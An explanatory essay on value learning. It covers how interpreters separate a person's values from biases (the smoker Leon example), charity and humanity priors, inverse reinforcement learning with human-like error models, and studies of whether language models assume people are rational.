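One argument is that a sensible account has to contain a lot of detail about bias. Experiments have shown that people will pay more for something after thinking about an irrelevant high number, such as the last digits of their social security number. A sensible account of Leon would have to specify how much this affects him, and why it affects what he pays for chocolate more than what he pays for wine. The strange accounts don't need this detail, since on the first two he never makes a mistake and on the third he always does. Armstrong and Mindermann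 add that people's judgements of rationality vary, and that thousands of years of thought about human rationality haven't produced a simple method for separating values from biases.

These arguments make it plausible that a sensible account is complex, but it might still be the simplest account of Leon's behaviour. His brain may produce that behaviour partly by weighing up what he wants, and the shortest program for the behaviour might have to do the same. The strange accounts would then contain that program plus a few extra lines. Even 20 extra bits would make each of them about a million times less probable than the sensible account.

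Physicists could also describe the universe in a degenerate way, by putting its whole history into the initial conditions and adopting laws that do nothing, yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics. The comparison is imperfect because physicists can test rival laws with new experiments, whereas two decompositions of the same policy agree about what Leon would do in any situation. Even if the sensible account is the simplest, the negated twin remains a problem, because a program that picks the lowest number is as short as one that picks the highest. Occam's razor therefore gives little reason to think that Leon wants to be healthy rather than ill.

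### Charity and humanity as priors

An interpreter can use either charity or humanity to choose among interpretations that fit the behaviour equally well. In the post *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong defines a "normative assumption" as anything that distinguishes between two decompositions of the same policy. He notes that because observation can't distinguish them, adding such an assumption is equivalent to changing their prior probabilities.

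The table gives the result of using each of five priors on Leon.

| What the prior favours | Indifferent | Greedy | Perverse | Negated twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short program | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Little regret | Survives | Survives | Excluded | Usually excluded |
| A planner that would serve most values well | Excluded | Survives with a better planner | Excluded | Usually excluded |
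| Planning as people do | Excluded | May survive with a human planner | Excluded | Excluded |
| Planning as people do and wanting what people want | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |

An interpreter who follows the rationality version of charity will look for the account on which Leon does best by his own standards. She can dismiss the perverse account, on which he always makes the worst choice. But on the greedy account he wants to do exactly what he does, so his regret is zero and no other account could make him look more successful. The indifferent account does equally well, because someone who values nothing can't fail by his own standards. If Leon in fact values his health and gives in to craving, an interpreter who tries to make him look as rational as possible will get him wrong.

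A weaker form of charity, like Lewis's, wouldn't have this effect. An interpreter who asks only that people be roughly rational can accept that Leon gives in to craving, but she has no reason to prefer this explanation to the greedy one.

She could instead judge the planner by how well it would serve other values. A reader's comment on Armstrong's *reward learning summary* proposes giving a planner a higher prior the more reward it would earn on average for a randomly selected reward function, with simple functions more likely to be drawn. The reader called this an evolutionary prior, reasoning that effective planners are more likely to exist. The indifferent planner scores badly because it would make Leon smoke on workdays even if he hated smoking. But a perfectly rational planner scores well, and it would also produce Leon's exact behaviour if behaving that way were all he wanted.

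Another reader, commenting on Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, suggested requiring a simple reward function as well as an effective planner. This counts against the greedy account, since a list of everything Leon would do in every situation is far from simple. But the reader noticed that the rule tends to pick out things people pursue only as a means to something else. If Leon works overtime to pay for his daughter's piano lessons, "he wants money" is a simple explanation of much of his week, but a program that accepted it might advise him to cancel the lessons to save money.

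A third reader thought that a single everyday act was enough to reject the strange accounts. He had picked up a kitchen knife and made a sandwich, when he could have hurt himself with the knife. Armstrong answered that it takes very little information to rule out any particular reward function, but that many others simpler than the right one would remain. A man who wanted to hurt himself but perversely acted against his own aims would also have made the sandwich. We dismiss this possibility because we know how people plan and that hardly anyone wants to be hurt.

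### Is likeness of pattern enough?

The principle of humanity draws on this kind of knowledge. People's values usually affect what they do, and people mostly act in ways that promote those values. The indifferent and perverse accounts of Leon don't fit this pattern, nor does the negated twin of the account on which he values his health. The greedy planner is also unlike a human planner, because it plans only one action ahead. But an interpreter could replace it with a human planner, with the usual biases, and still attribute very strange values to Leon. The second half of Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that if a planner can produce a given policy, some reward function makes it do so.

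Whether Grandy's principle excludes strange values depends on how much of the pattern has to match. It allows a man to love olives when the interpreter hates them, provided that his tastes affect his actions in the same way that hers affect her own. If only this connection between desire and action matters, Leon could have a basic desire to smoke on workdays, another to refrain at weekends, and thousands more for the other things he does. But Grandy also spoke of relations between desires and the world, which might include how people come to have their desires. An interpreter could then object that most of our particular desires come from more general ones, such as a desire for comfort or company, and that nothing explains how Leon acquired thousands of unconnected ones.

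This objection is weaker against one or two odd desires. In a later post, also called *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong compares three ways of changing what people will pay for something: they hear a random number beforehand, the seller compliments or insults them, or the seller does so knowing that the exchange will be broadcast to the world. Even if each raised the price by the same amount, Armstrong would call the effect of the number a bias and the effect of the public compliment perfectly rational, with the private compliment somewhere in between.

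An interpreter could know exactly how these influences affect people and still not know which of them lead to mistakes. We call the effect of the random number a mistake because we assume nobody cares about paying a price close to a number they have just heard. We don't call the effect of the public compliment a mistake, because people care about their reputation.

A reader's comment on the same post applies this to money pumps, which philosophers often use to demonstrate irrationality. A man pays a little for each of a series of trades and ends up with what he started with. He seems to have wasted his money, unless he enjoys trading and was paying for that enjoyment.

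A similar pattern is therefore not enough unless it already includes some common basic desires. Lewis's 1974 principle of charity did include them, since it required the same basic values behind Karl's desires and ours. An interpreter who adds this requirement can exclude the greedy account of Leon, but she may also exclude desires that some people really have. If every smoker she knows wants to stop, she may treat Leon's considered preference for smoking as a weakness.

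### Seven days out of ten

Suppose Leon's habits change, and he now smokes on 7 days out of 10, with no pattern to the days. He might value smoking and act on this value 70 per cent of the time, or he might value abstaining and lapse 70 per cent of the time. Both hypotheses give a probability of 0.7 that he smokes on any given day, so his smoking is not evidence for one over the other.

An interpreter who follows charity might start with odds of 95 to 5 that Leon values smoking, because she expects people to do what they value. One who follows humanity and knows something about craving might start with odds of 40 to 60. Their odds will be unchanged after ten days of observation, and even after ten years if he keeps smoking at the same rate. By then both interpreters will be equally good at predicting how often he smokes, but only the one who follows charity would give him cigarettes as a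 present.

Each hypothesis is the other with the signs reversed. If smoking and abstaining differ in value by 1 unit, the first corresponds to a β of about 0.85 in the noisy choice rule, and the second to a β of about −0.85. Inverse planners normally don't allow a negative β, so whatever someone does more often must be what he values more. This is a stronger version of the charitable interpreter's prior, because it gives the first hypothesis a probability of 100% and the second 0%.

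Other evidence can change the odds, but only with further assumptions. Suppose Leon buys nicotine patches, and both interpreters think that people shopping calmly follow their values nine times out of ten. The purchase is then nine times as likely if he values abstaining as if he values smoking. The odds that he values smoking fall to about 68 to 32 for the first interpreter and 7 to 93 for the second. Both assume that calm choices are better evidence of his values than choices made while craving a cigarette. A third interpreter who thinks Leon bought the patches only to satisfy his doctor would have no reason to change her odds.

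### Where could shared priors come from?

People often agree about one another's mistakes. Armstrong says he has never heard anyone argue that people value paying prices close to random numbers. Since behaviour alone can't produce such agreement, he and Mindermann conclude that people "must be using shared priors, beyond simplicity, that are not learned from observations". Judgements of rationality vary between and within cultures, so the agreement is far from complete, but even partial agreement needs explaining.

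The inference is sound if "observations" means only other people's behaviour. But people also learn from what others tell them and from their own experience of wanting to do things and failing.

Leon saying that he wishes he didn't smoke wouldn't show which decomposition is right, because speech is part of his policy, and the strange decompositions account for it as well as the sensible ones do. In his post on regret, *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong imagines a man who receives either a sword or an iPhone by chance, and who says he is happy if he gets the sword and unhappy if he gets the iPhone. If the interpreter assumes that his expressions of regret are truthful, she can conclude that he prefers the sword. She still can't rule out that he is perverse, since he may have wanted the sword, tried to lie about it and failed.

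She can also watch whether he tries to get the sword. If he does so repeatedly, she would need a complicated account to make him rational about getting swords but perverse about lying, so simplicity now gives her a reason to prefer the ordinary explanation. But people aren't always truthful about their regrets, especially when a relative has just given them a present. The interpreter could ask others which statements to trust, but Armstrong points out in a later post that their answers would be more statements of the same kind.

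Lewis considered a similar regress about reference. Hilary Putnam had argued that we can't fix what our words refer to by saying more, because the additional words would need interpreting too. Lewis agreed, but he thought it obvious that our words have fairly definite meanings, so he concluded that something other than our own stipulations must help fix those meanings.

Testimony can still explain why members of a culture share many of their priors. A child may learn from her parents that smokers often want to stop. But to learn this, she must already assume that they are mostly sincere and reasonably good at saying what they mean, and she can't have acquired that assumption entirely from what they told her.

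Introspection is a stronger challenge to Armstrong and Mindermann's inference. A woman who resolves not to smoke and then lights a cigarette seems to know both what she valued and what she did. If so, she has seen her own planner at work, and after enough such experiences she could learn how craving or tiredness affects it without watching other people. But to apply this knowledge to Leon, she must assume that his planner resembles hers, and his behaviour can't confirm this without further assumptions about his values. People with similar minds who all made this assumption would tend to agree about Leon, even if nobody had taught them a common theory.

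Inner access may not tell her what she values, either. When she craves a cigarette and also wishes she didn't, she is aware of both states but still has to decide which counts as her value and which as an obstacle to it. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a similar difficulty for someone who can inspect a mind from outside. Alice is playing poker against Bob and decides to call. She may want to win money and have worked out from the cards that her hand is probably better. Or she may want Bob to win, because she is attracted to him, and have judged from his confidence that he will. Someone who could read her algorithm might see whether it used the cards or Bob's behaviour, but would also have to know what each part represented.

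In an even simpler case of Armstrong's, knowing a machine's complete algorithm still doesn't settle what it wants. The machine keeps pressing one button until an outside observer presses a switch, and then it keeps pressing a second button. It may want to press the first button, in which case the switch forces it to act against its wishes. It may want to press the second, in which case the switch frees it to do so. Or the switch may change what it wants.

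Armstrong thinks normative assumptions partly define a person's values, rather than helping us discover values that are already definite, so we should judge the assumptions by whether they give a definition we can accept. A reader of his post on regret observed that this seems to assume there are no independent facts about value. If there is already a fact about whether Leon values smoking, people could share the same prior and all be wrong about him.

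## What have experiments with human-like models of error shown?

An interpreter who assumes that someone plans as people do needs an account of how people plan, including the mistakes they make. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) wrote part of such an account into a computer program that allows for false beliefs and for preferences that change as a temptation gets closer. The program is designed to infer from a person's behaviour both what they want and which of these weaknesses they have.

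### Temptation on the way to lunch

Many people would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30. When the thirtieth day comes, they change their minds. Hyperbolic discounting describes this pattern by dividing the value of a reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k measures the person's impatience. If k is 1 and d is in days, $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth only 55. Thirty days in advance, the $100 is worth about 3.2 and the $110 about 3.4.

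Evans and colleagues call a person who discounts in this way naive if she expects to keep her present preferences, and sophisticated if she knows that she will be tempted. In their example, Alice sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop on the way and goes in. She can't simply have wanted a doughnut, because another branch of the shop was closer to where she started.

Suppose a doughnut is worth 10 to Alice when she eats it and −6 one step later, when she regrets it. A meal at the café is worth 2 at first and 8 one step later. The doughnut shop is five steps from her starting point and the café is eight. If k is 1, the café looks better when she sets out, at 1.02 against 0.81. At the door of the shop, the doughnut is worth 7, while the café, still three steps away, is worth only 2.1. Beth has the same tastes but is sophisticated, so she takes a longer route to the café that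 avoids the shop.

The program starts by treating a range of possible tastes, beliefs, levels of impatience and levels of randomness as equally likely, then applies Bayes's rule. It infers that Alice either chooses very randomly or is naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the doughnut, but not by enough to have resisted the doughnut. When the program also allows for uncertainty about what she knows, it finds further explanations, for example that she didn't know the nearer branch was open.

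In a harder case, someone goes to the doughnut shop on two days and takes Beth's long route to the café on a third. A program that allows only for random error infers that he prefers doughnuts and attributes the third day to chance. The program that allows for temptation gives a probability of 0.59 that he prefers the café.

Evans and colleagues compared these conclusions with those of human judges. When 120 people who had seen evidence that Alice or Beth liked the café rated explanations of her route, they rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice and avoiding it highest for Beth. Other participants, who knew less about her, wrote their own explanations, and more often mentioned false beliefs or a simple preference. The program ranked the same three kinds of explanation highest. In the case with three lunches, only 54 per cent of 50 judges thought the man preferred the café, but hardly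 anyone should have thought so if people judged only by how often he went to each place.

The researchers drew these routes themselves, so there was no real Alice whose preferences the judges could identify. The judges' agreement with the program shows that it interprets behaviour roughly as people do. The experiment therefore tests how well the program follows the principle of humanity, but not whether people's interpretations are true. If people generally mistook a fondness for doughnuts for weakness of will, a program that made the same mistake would score well. Evans and colleagues relied on human judges because people have experience of such everyday situations, but they listed finding a better standard as a priority for later work.

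### Plans that go wrong

People also fail to get what they want because they don't think far enough ahead. The noisy choice rule handles this badly, because it assumes that someone has worked out the value of every option and errs only when choosing among them. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) instead modelled an agent that plans a few steps, carries them out and then plans again. Their program inferred goals more accurately than one based on the noisy rule, even when the agent's plan failed. It often needed far less computation too, because it didn't have to work out the best plan for every possible goal in advance.

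One test case is a maze containing coloured gems, some behind locked doors. Each key works only once. An agent that wants the red gem uses its key on the first door in the way, then finds a second locked door it cannot open. A program that assumes the agent plans well treats this as evidence that the agent doesn't want the red gem, since a good planner who wanted it would have collected more keys first.

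Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, added two more kinds of mistake: slips, such as walking a step too far, and confusion about the goal, such as spelling "pear" as "paer". They showed 18 people the journeys of 16 agents through such mazes. In the example with the red gem, people recognised the agent's goal as soon as it opened the first door, though they could see that the agent would never reach the gem. The inference based on the noisy rule shifted towards the yellow gem, the only one the agent could still reach without a key.

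The model with human-like mistakes had a correlation of 0.87 with people's judgements across all 16 journeys, the highest of any model tested. It did slightly worse than simpler models on journeys that contained only slips. The researchers had chosen each agent's goal, so there was a right answer, and they paid participants more for giving that goal a high probability. But they had also chosen the agents' mistakes, and picked ones that people would recognise. An interpreter who assumes that others are like her should do well under those conditions.

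### Learning the mistakes from data

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes two ways to make models of human behaviour more accurate. Researchers can add known biases by hand, as in the programs above, or have a program learn the biases from data. Learning them is attractive because nobody has a complete list of human biases, and adding the wrong one to a model can be worse than adding none.

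*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the danger of assuming the wrong bias. A graduate student starts a paper a month before it is due, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline because she underestimated the work. A program that explained her behaviour by hyperbolic discounting might conclude that she enjoys writing late at night, and delete her draft so that she could write it again.

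Behaviour alone can't show both what a person wants and how she plans, so Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They also gave one version of their program the person's goals in some of those tasks, so that it could learn how she tends to go wrong. The other version started with a model of her planning as close to rational, then adjusted it.

They tested both versions on 12 simulated people finding their way around a grid. Some were rational, while others were short-sighted, impatient, or too confident or too timid about risks, and half also chose partly at random. A program's score was the percentage of the maximum reward that a simulated person would get if the program acted on the values it had inferred. On average, a program that assumed perfect rationality scored 67 per cent and one that assumed noisy rationality scored 80. The version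 that learned from known values scored 90, and the one that started from near-rationality scored 86.

To learn someone's way of planning, however, the program had to use a neural network, which could only approximate a planner. When the simulated person was perfectly rational, an exact planner scored 98 per cent and the two learning programs about 87. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss was much larger than the gain from learning biases. Their full results are more favourable to learning, since the exact planner averaged only 72 per cent across all 12 simulated people because it did very badly with some of those who chose noisily. An exact planner that allowed for the right amount of noise would presumably have done better, but someone would have had to know that amount first.

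For some tasks, the version that did best had to be told what the person wanted. In a simulation, the researchers can supply this information. With real people, someone has to decide that the student wanted to meet her deadline before a program can learn from her that people underestimate how long things take. That decision rests on what we know about human desires, which is what an interpreter following the principle of humanity would consult.

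### Mistakes that reveal what people want

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that irrationality can make people's values easier to infer, if the interpreter knows what kind it is.

One example is a simulated driver who has to change lanes. A driver who plans well ahead merges into the gap between two cars whether she cares a little or a lot about speed, so watching her reveals almost nothing about how much she cares. A short-sighted driver's behavior does reveal her preference, because she tries to overtake by going off the road if she cares a lot about speed and merges if she cares less.

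Chan and colleagues considered four possible sets of values for the driver. They scored a program by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct set, so lower scores were better. A program that had learned nothing would score ln 4, or about 1.386. The program scored 1.383 after watching a driver who planned seven steps ahead, and 0.690 after watching one who planned only three. The second score is about what it would have got by ruling out two of the four sets.

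In small artificial worlds, seven of eight kinds of irrationality could also make values easier to infer than perfect rationality did, if they were present to the right degree. The eight included optimism, hyperbolic discounting and an exaggerated sense of control. Even random noise can help, because how often someone picks the option they like less is evidence of how strongly they prefer the other. If Leon always chose tea over coffee, an interpreter would know that he preferred tea but not how strongly.

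These gains depend on having roughly the right model. When the program wrongly assumed noisy rationality, it could do worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior. For example, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because he never looks far enough ahead to notice a larger one. A program that assumes he considered both will infer that he doesn't much want the larger one. In many cases, a program that assumed the right kind of irrationality but the wrong degree still did better than one that assumed noisy rationality. This is encouraging for interpreters who use themselves as a model, since someone who is a little short-sighted may understand a very short-sighted person better than a perfect planner would.

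Chan and colleagues used simulated people because they saw no reliable way to check the results on real ones. They could have compared the values a program inferred from participants' behaviour with the values participants reported, but this would have required assumptions about how people's reports relate to what they really value, and the experiment would not have revealed errors in those assumptions.

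Researchers are still making these models more detailed. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) concerns people who look further ahead in some situations than in others. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) applies a similar idea to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a language model on people's judgements of its answers.

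### How much does a small error matter?

No model of human behaviour will ever be exactly right. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) showed in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a small error in an interpreter's model can lead to either a small error or a disastrous one in the values she infers.

Their first result is that when actions can vary continuously, as in steering a car, someone could behave almost exactly as a program expects and still lead it to a badly wrong conclusion about her values. They prove this by changing how likely the person was to perform the specific actions the program has seen, and no others. This case is contrived, since real people's biases do not depend on which actions an observer happens to record.

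Their second result rules out such cases by assuming that behaviour depends smoothly on values. Roughly, an option that has become less attractive as someone's values shift must not become more attractive again as they shift further in the same direction. If a woman already prefers chocolate to vanilla, for example, making chocolate still more valuable to her should never lead her to choose vanilla. On this assumption,

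average squared error in the inferred values ≤ (2/c) × D

where D measures how far her actual choices diverge from those the model predicts, and c measures how sharply her behaviour depends on her values. If the interpreter halves D by improving her model, she also halves the largest error she has to worry about. Hong and colleagues admit that the assumption fails even in some simple navigation problems.

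In another experiment, ten people steered a spacecraft towards a landing pad in a computer game. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. A program then inferred where the pad was from a simulation of their play. Its estimates kept improving as its model of the players changed step by step from a near-perfect pilot to an accurate copy of them. The researchers could check those estimates because the game set the players' goal.

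Skalse and Abate (2024) are more pessimistic in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They show that if an interpreter is even slightly wrong about how much someone discounts the future, or about how his actions affect the world, the values she infers are not guaranteed to be close to his true ones.

To see why, suppose that a man values a reward one step away at 0.91 of what it would be worth now, but the interpreter thinks the figure is 0.90. She considers the strange hypothesis that he gains 900 whenever he enters a café and loses 1,000 when he leaves one step later. The gain and loss cancel out by her figure, since 900 − 0.90 × 1,000 = 0, so the hypothesis fits his behaviour as well as one without them. But by his own figure, each visit would leave him 10 worse off. If the gain and loss were a thousand times larger, each visit would leave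 him 10,000 worse off, which could outweigh everything else he cares about.

An error about β, the reliability of someone's choices, only rescales the inferred values without changing their order, as long as β is positive.

Hong and colleagues also derived a limit on the damage from a wrong discount rate, which these results seem to contradict, but they assumed that only one set of values fits the behaviour best. Skalse and Abate reject that assumption, and it is false in the café example, where infinitely many pairs of gains and losses cancel out. They also object to measuring error by the squared difference between two sets of values. If a man barely prefers tea to coffee and the interpreter thinks he barely prefers coffee, she will always bring him the wrong drink, even though the two sets of values are almost the same.

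Skalse and Abate's theorems show what an interpreter can't rule out, but they don't show that she will usually go wrong. Skalse and Abate suggest that she might avoid some of the trouble by considering only certain kinds of values, as long as these include the true ones. An interpreter who knows people would dismiss the idea that a man gains 900 by walking through a café door, but to do so she needs assumptions about what people want as well as how they plan.

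### Do language models expect people to be rational?

Large language models are trained on a great deal of writing about human weakness, which might lead them to allow for it. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, tested this with choices between gambles. For example, a participant might choose between a certain $5 and a 50% chance of $11. The gamble pays more on average, $5.50, but a cautious person would take the $5.

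The researchers had records of people's choices in 9,831 such problems and asked five language models to predict a participant's choice in each. When OpenAI's GPT-4o reasoned step by step before answering, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with a rule that always picks the gamble with the higher average payoff, while people's actual choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with it.

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because GPT-4o gave a single answer for each problem, as the rule does, while the human figure was the share of people who chose each gamble. Those shares wouldn't have matched the rule perfectly even if most people had followed it every time. GPT-4o's predictions also correlated better with people's choices than the rule did (0.61 versus 0.48), so they reflected something about people beyond the rule. But they still followed the rule far more closely than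 people do.

This is the rationality version of charity, since the model calculates which gamble is better and predicts that people will choose it. An interpreter who followed the principle of humanity would expect people to be cautious about likely gains and to take chances on unlikely ones, as buyers of lottery tickets do. GPT-4o predicted less rational choices when the researchers asked it what monkeys would choose, and those predictions were closer to what people had chosen.

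Without step-by-step reasoning, the models' predictions followed the rule much less closely, but they still didn't match people's choices well. GPT-4 Turbo's predictions had a correlation of 0.60 with those choices, and sometimes seemed not to depend on the probabilities at all.

Liu and colleagues also tested the reverse inference, from choices to preferences. In an earlier experiment by Alan Jern and colleagues, people ranked 47 choices by how strongly each suggested that someone liked a particular sweet. Giving up two other sweets for it, for example, is stronger evidence than giving up one. People's rankings correlated at 0.98 with a rational model's, and GPT-4o's correlated at 0.97 with people's. When electric shocks replaced the sweets, GPT-4o's correlation with people fell to 0.87.

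In this task, too, people interpreted one another charitably. That seems to conflict with the experiments on doughnuts and gems, in which they readily recognised temptation and bad planning. The difference may be that a single choice among sweets gives no sign of a mistake, whereas Alice's detour and the agent's wasted key are hard to explain without one. People may start by assuming that others are rational and look for a weakness only when that assumption fails to explain what someone does, much as Dennett recommended.

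Human interpreters might also have overestimated how rationally people gamble. Liu and colleagues cite a 2006 study by David Faro and Yuval Rottenstreich, in which people expected others to be both less cautious and less reckless than they were. Liu and colleagues didn't ask people to predict the same gambles as the language models, so we can't say whether people would have done better. The principle of humanity improves these predictions only if the interpreter draws on how people actually choose, and her everyday impression of them may make them seem more rational than they are.

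The models in that study date from 2024, and later research has mostly examined what models choose for themselves. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) found that leading models trained to reason choose between gambles almost as a perfectly rational agent would. According to *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), such models maximise expected gains unless instructed otherwise. One model, asked to show fear, wrote that it should gamble according to the expected values but would avoid gambles because the user wanted fear.

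Other results are more mixed. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that more advanced models gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences but often gave rational answers to questions about beliefs. The advanced models in *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026), which appears to be a version of the same study, were of the same generation as those Liu and colleagues tested.

A model that gambles rationally could still predict that people won't, so these findings don't show whether the models of 2026 overestimate how rational people are. There is some reason to suspect they do. When Liu and colleagues told GPT-4o to make the choices itself as if it were a participant, it followed the rule about as closely as when it predicted other people's choices, with a correlation of 0.90.

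### Predicting choices without explaining them

Developers could try to correct this by training models on people's actual choices. The best-known attempt is Centaur, a language model that researchers trained on people's choices in psychology experiments and released in October 2024. They wanted a model that could "predict and simulate human behaviour in any domain", according to *Not Even Wrong* (2025), a critique of the project.

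One test of Centaur uses the two-step task. A participant makes a first choice, which usually leads to one second stage but occasionally to another, and the second stage may give a reward. Suppose she wins a reward at the less likely stage. If she understands the task, she will switch her first choice next time, because the other option is more likely to lead back to the stage that rewarded her, whereas if she just repeats whatever worked, she will choose the same option again. People differ in how much they rely on each strategy, and Centaur reproduces that range.

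*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) reports that Centaur's average error on this task, measured as the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each actual choice, was 0.51. This corresponds to a typical probability of about 60 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing between two options. The critique also raises the question of whether Centaur only produces human-like output or also respects the limits that theories of human learning place on how people arrive at their choices. *Not Even Wrong* argues that Centaur can lead only to a unified model of behaviour, not of cognition, because it offers no mechanism of thought.

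Other evidence suggests that similar choices can have different causes. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, gave 12 language models choices between a standard product and a better, more expensive one. Like people, every model chose the expensive product more often when the context suggested a treat than when it suggested a routine purchase. According to the theory of human choice that the researchers were testing, people do this because a treat makes them care more about quality and less about price. In the ten models where the researchers could measure these two changes, both occurred in only 26 per cent of the combinations of model and context. The comparison depends on the theory being right about people, since no humans answered the same questions.

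*Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice* (2024) describes a small language model trained only on arithmetic. Although the model had learned nothing about people, its internal representations helped predict how they choose between gambles and between earlier and later rewards.

The missing mechanism matters for learning what people value. Evans and colleagues pointed out that a model could predict the behaviour of a smoker who wishes to quit and still fail to identify what he values.

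Shah and colleagues measured prediction and values separately, and found that they can come apart completely. They tested how well each program predicted a simulated person's moves after they had rearranged the walls of the grid. These are the results for the perfectly rational person:

| How the program inferred values | Moves it predicted | Reward from acting on those values |
|---|---|---|
| Learned planner and values together, with no starting assumption | 72% | 3% |
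| Learned both, starting from a rational planner | 64% | 89% |
| Learned the planner from tasks with known values | 62% | 87% |
| Used an exact rational planner | 26% | 98% |

The program that best predicted the person's moves learned almost nothing useful about what she wanted. Its planner and its values together reproduced her moves well, but the values were useless to any planner that worked differently. The exact planner made the worst predictions, partly because several moves were often equally good and it had no way to predict which one she would choose, but it still inferred where she wanted to go.

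Centaur could at best supply Leon's policy, meaning what he would do in each situation. An interpreter would still have to decide which of his actions were mistakes. Mistakes are easy to identify in the two-step task because the experimenters decide what earns money and can assume that participants want it. No experimenter has set the payoffs for Leon's smoking, so an interpreter can't identify his mistakes this way.

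## May an AI system use its own psychology to infer human values?

An interpreter can't say which of Leon's cigarettes were mistakes without assuming something about how he plans or what he wants. A human who follows Grandy bases that assumption on her own psychology. For an AI system, the principle of humanity amounts to two different instructions.

### Modelling people on oneself, or on people

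Grandy's standard was similarity to "our own" minds. A person can apply it by modelling others on herself, since both are human. An AI system may get different results depending on whether it models people on itself or on other people.

Suppose the program that does Leon's shopping never craves anything and always takes the shortest route to its goal. If it assumes Leon is like itself, it will conclude from his smoking on 7 days out of 10 that he values smoking. It may conclude that he would rather abstain if it models him on people instead, because it will then allow for craving.

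Grandy's reasoning favours using a person as the model for other people. He recommended using oneself as the model because people predict one another that way, and it works only as far as they are alike. The same condition applies to Gordon's argument that simulation saves effort. A program very unlike us would save the same effort but get wrong answers. It would need a body of knowledge about human minds, which theory theorists think we all have, and it would have to get that knowledge from people.

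Language models blur this distinction because they learned from human writing, including what smokers have written about craving. It is also unclear what a language model's own psychology would be, since it can play many characters. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) trained simple programs, called probes, to predict a model's preferences from its internal activity while it played one character. When a probe was applied to another character, its errors leaned towards the preferences of the character it had been trained on. If every character were a variation on the model's default assistant, one might expect the errors to lean towards the assistant's preferences instead.

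### Four ways to choose between interpretations

The program that shops for Leon could base its assumptions about him on its own cognition, on a simulator of human behaviour, on a simulator of how people judge one another, or on what Leon says about himself. Leon may smoke because he values it, or he may value abstaining and often lapse, and both explanations fit his behaviour equally well.

A program can use its own cognition to break the tie, but different programs may break it in opposite ways. Choi, Hong and Kim (2024), in *People will agree what I think*, gave language models the four stories that Ross, Greene and House had used to study false consensus, and told each model to answer as 40 different students. GPT-4 and LLaMA 2 agreed to sign the release for the supermarket commercial all 40 times, while Claude 3 Opus and Mixtral never did. Among the Stanford students, 66 per cent would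 have signed. A program that modelled people on itself might therefore judge either refusing or signing to be strange, depending on the model.

A simulator of behaviour, however good it is, can't decide between the two explanations, because both predict the same behaviour. Armstrong (2019), in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, imagines a superintelligent AI that has all the world's video feeds, predicts people perfectly, and still concludes that they are fully rational. "It would not be wrong," he writes, since no observation could refute it. Existing simulators are also far from perfect. On *BehaviorBench* (2026), which compares the spread of models' answers with the spread of people's, the best result on each task was on average 4.6 times as far from the human data as resampled human answers were.

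A program can use a simulator of human judgement to choose between explanations that fit the behaviour equally well. Suppose the simulator predicts that, of 100 people who know a smoker like Leon, 60 would say he wants to stop but gives in, 40 would say he enjoys smoking, and none would say his only desire is to do exactly what he does. The program could use odds of 60 to 40 as its prior and ignore strange explanations like the last one.

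A perfect simulator of behaviour would also predict what Leon's friends say about him, so it would contain the same information. Treating their opinions as evidence of his values, and not just as more behaviour to predict, breaks the tie, but doing so is a normative assumption.

Such a program would repeat people's mistakes about one another. Bierbrauer's observers greatly underestimated how many people would obey an order to give a stranger electric shocks. Someone who thinks hardly anyone would obey may conclude that a man who does is unusually cruel. A program that learned from such judges would make the same mistake, and the man's later behaviour might never correct it.

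Leon's own account can break the tie if the program assumes that he is sincere and knows what he wants. It can also reveal values that he has had no occasion to act on. In *AI and My Values* (2026), a language model inferred people's values from their casual conversations with it. Each person then compared the result with a chart based on their answers to a standard questionnaire, without knowing which was which. They judged the questionnaire chart to be the better picture of their values in 75 per cent of cases.

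One man rated his country's security 5 out of 6 for importance, but the model rated it 2 because he had never mentioned it. When he read the model's fluent explanation, he began to doubt his own answer. A program that relies on people's answers about themselves should therefore collect those answers before showing people its own.

A program could also infer some of Leon's values from his other values. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues that this is possible because human values have a rational structure. If Leon hopes to see his grandchildren grow up, for example, he has a reason to value his health. But this method assumes that his values fit together sensibly, so it depends on a form of charity.

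### Armstrong's proposals

In the post *Humans interpreting humans*, Armstrong proposes using people's judgements of one another as the missing assumption. He notes that nearly everyone would agree that a man who turns red, shouts at you and punches you is probably angry, or that drunk people are worse at carrying out long-term plans. He suggests that people agree because they share the same mental machinery for assessing others, and that they also use it to assess themselves. His normative assumption is that one human's model of another's preferences and rationality is informative about the other's actual preferences and rationality, though it can be wrong.

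A reader of the post doubted that an outside observer could use these judgements so easily. People present when a man shouts usually know whether he means it, but an observer who isn't human might not be able to tell whether the shouting is a friend's passing tantrum, a threat, a joke or a scene from a play. The reader also wondered whether what people call their goals might only be signals to one another.

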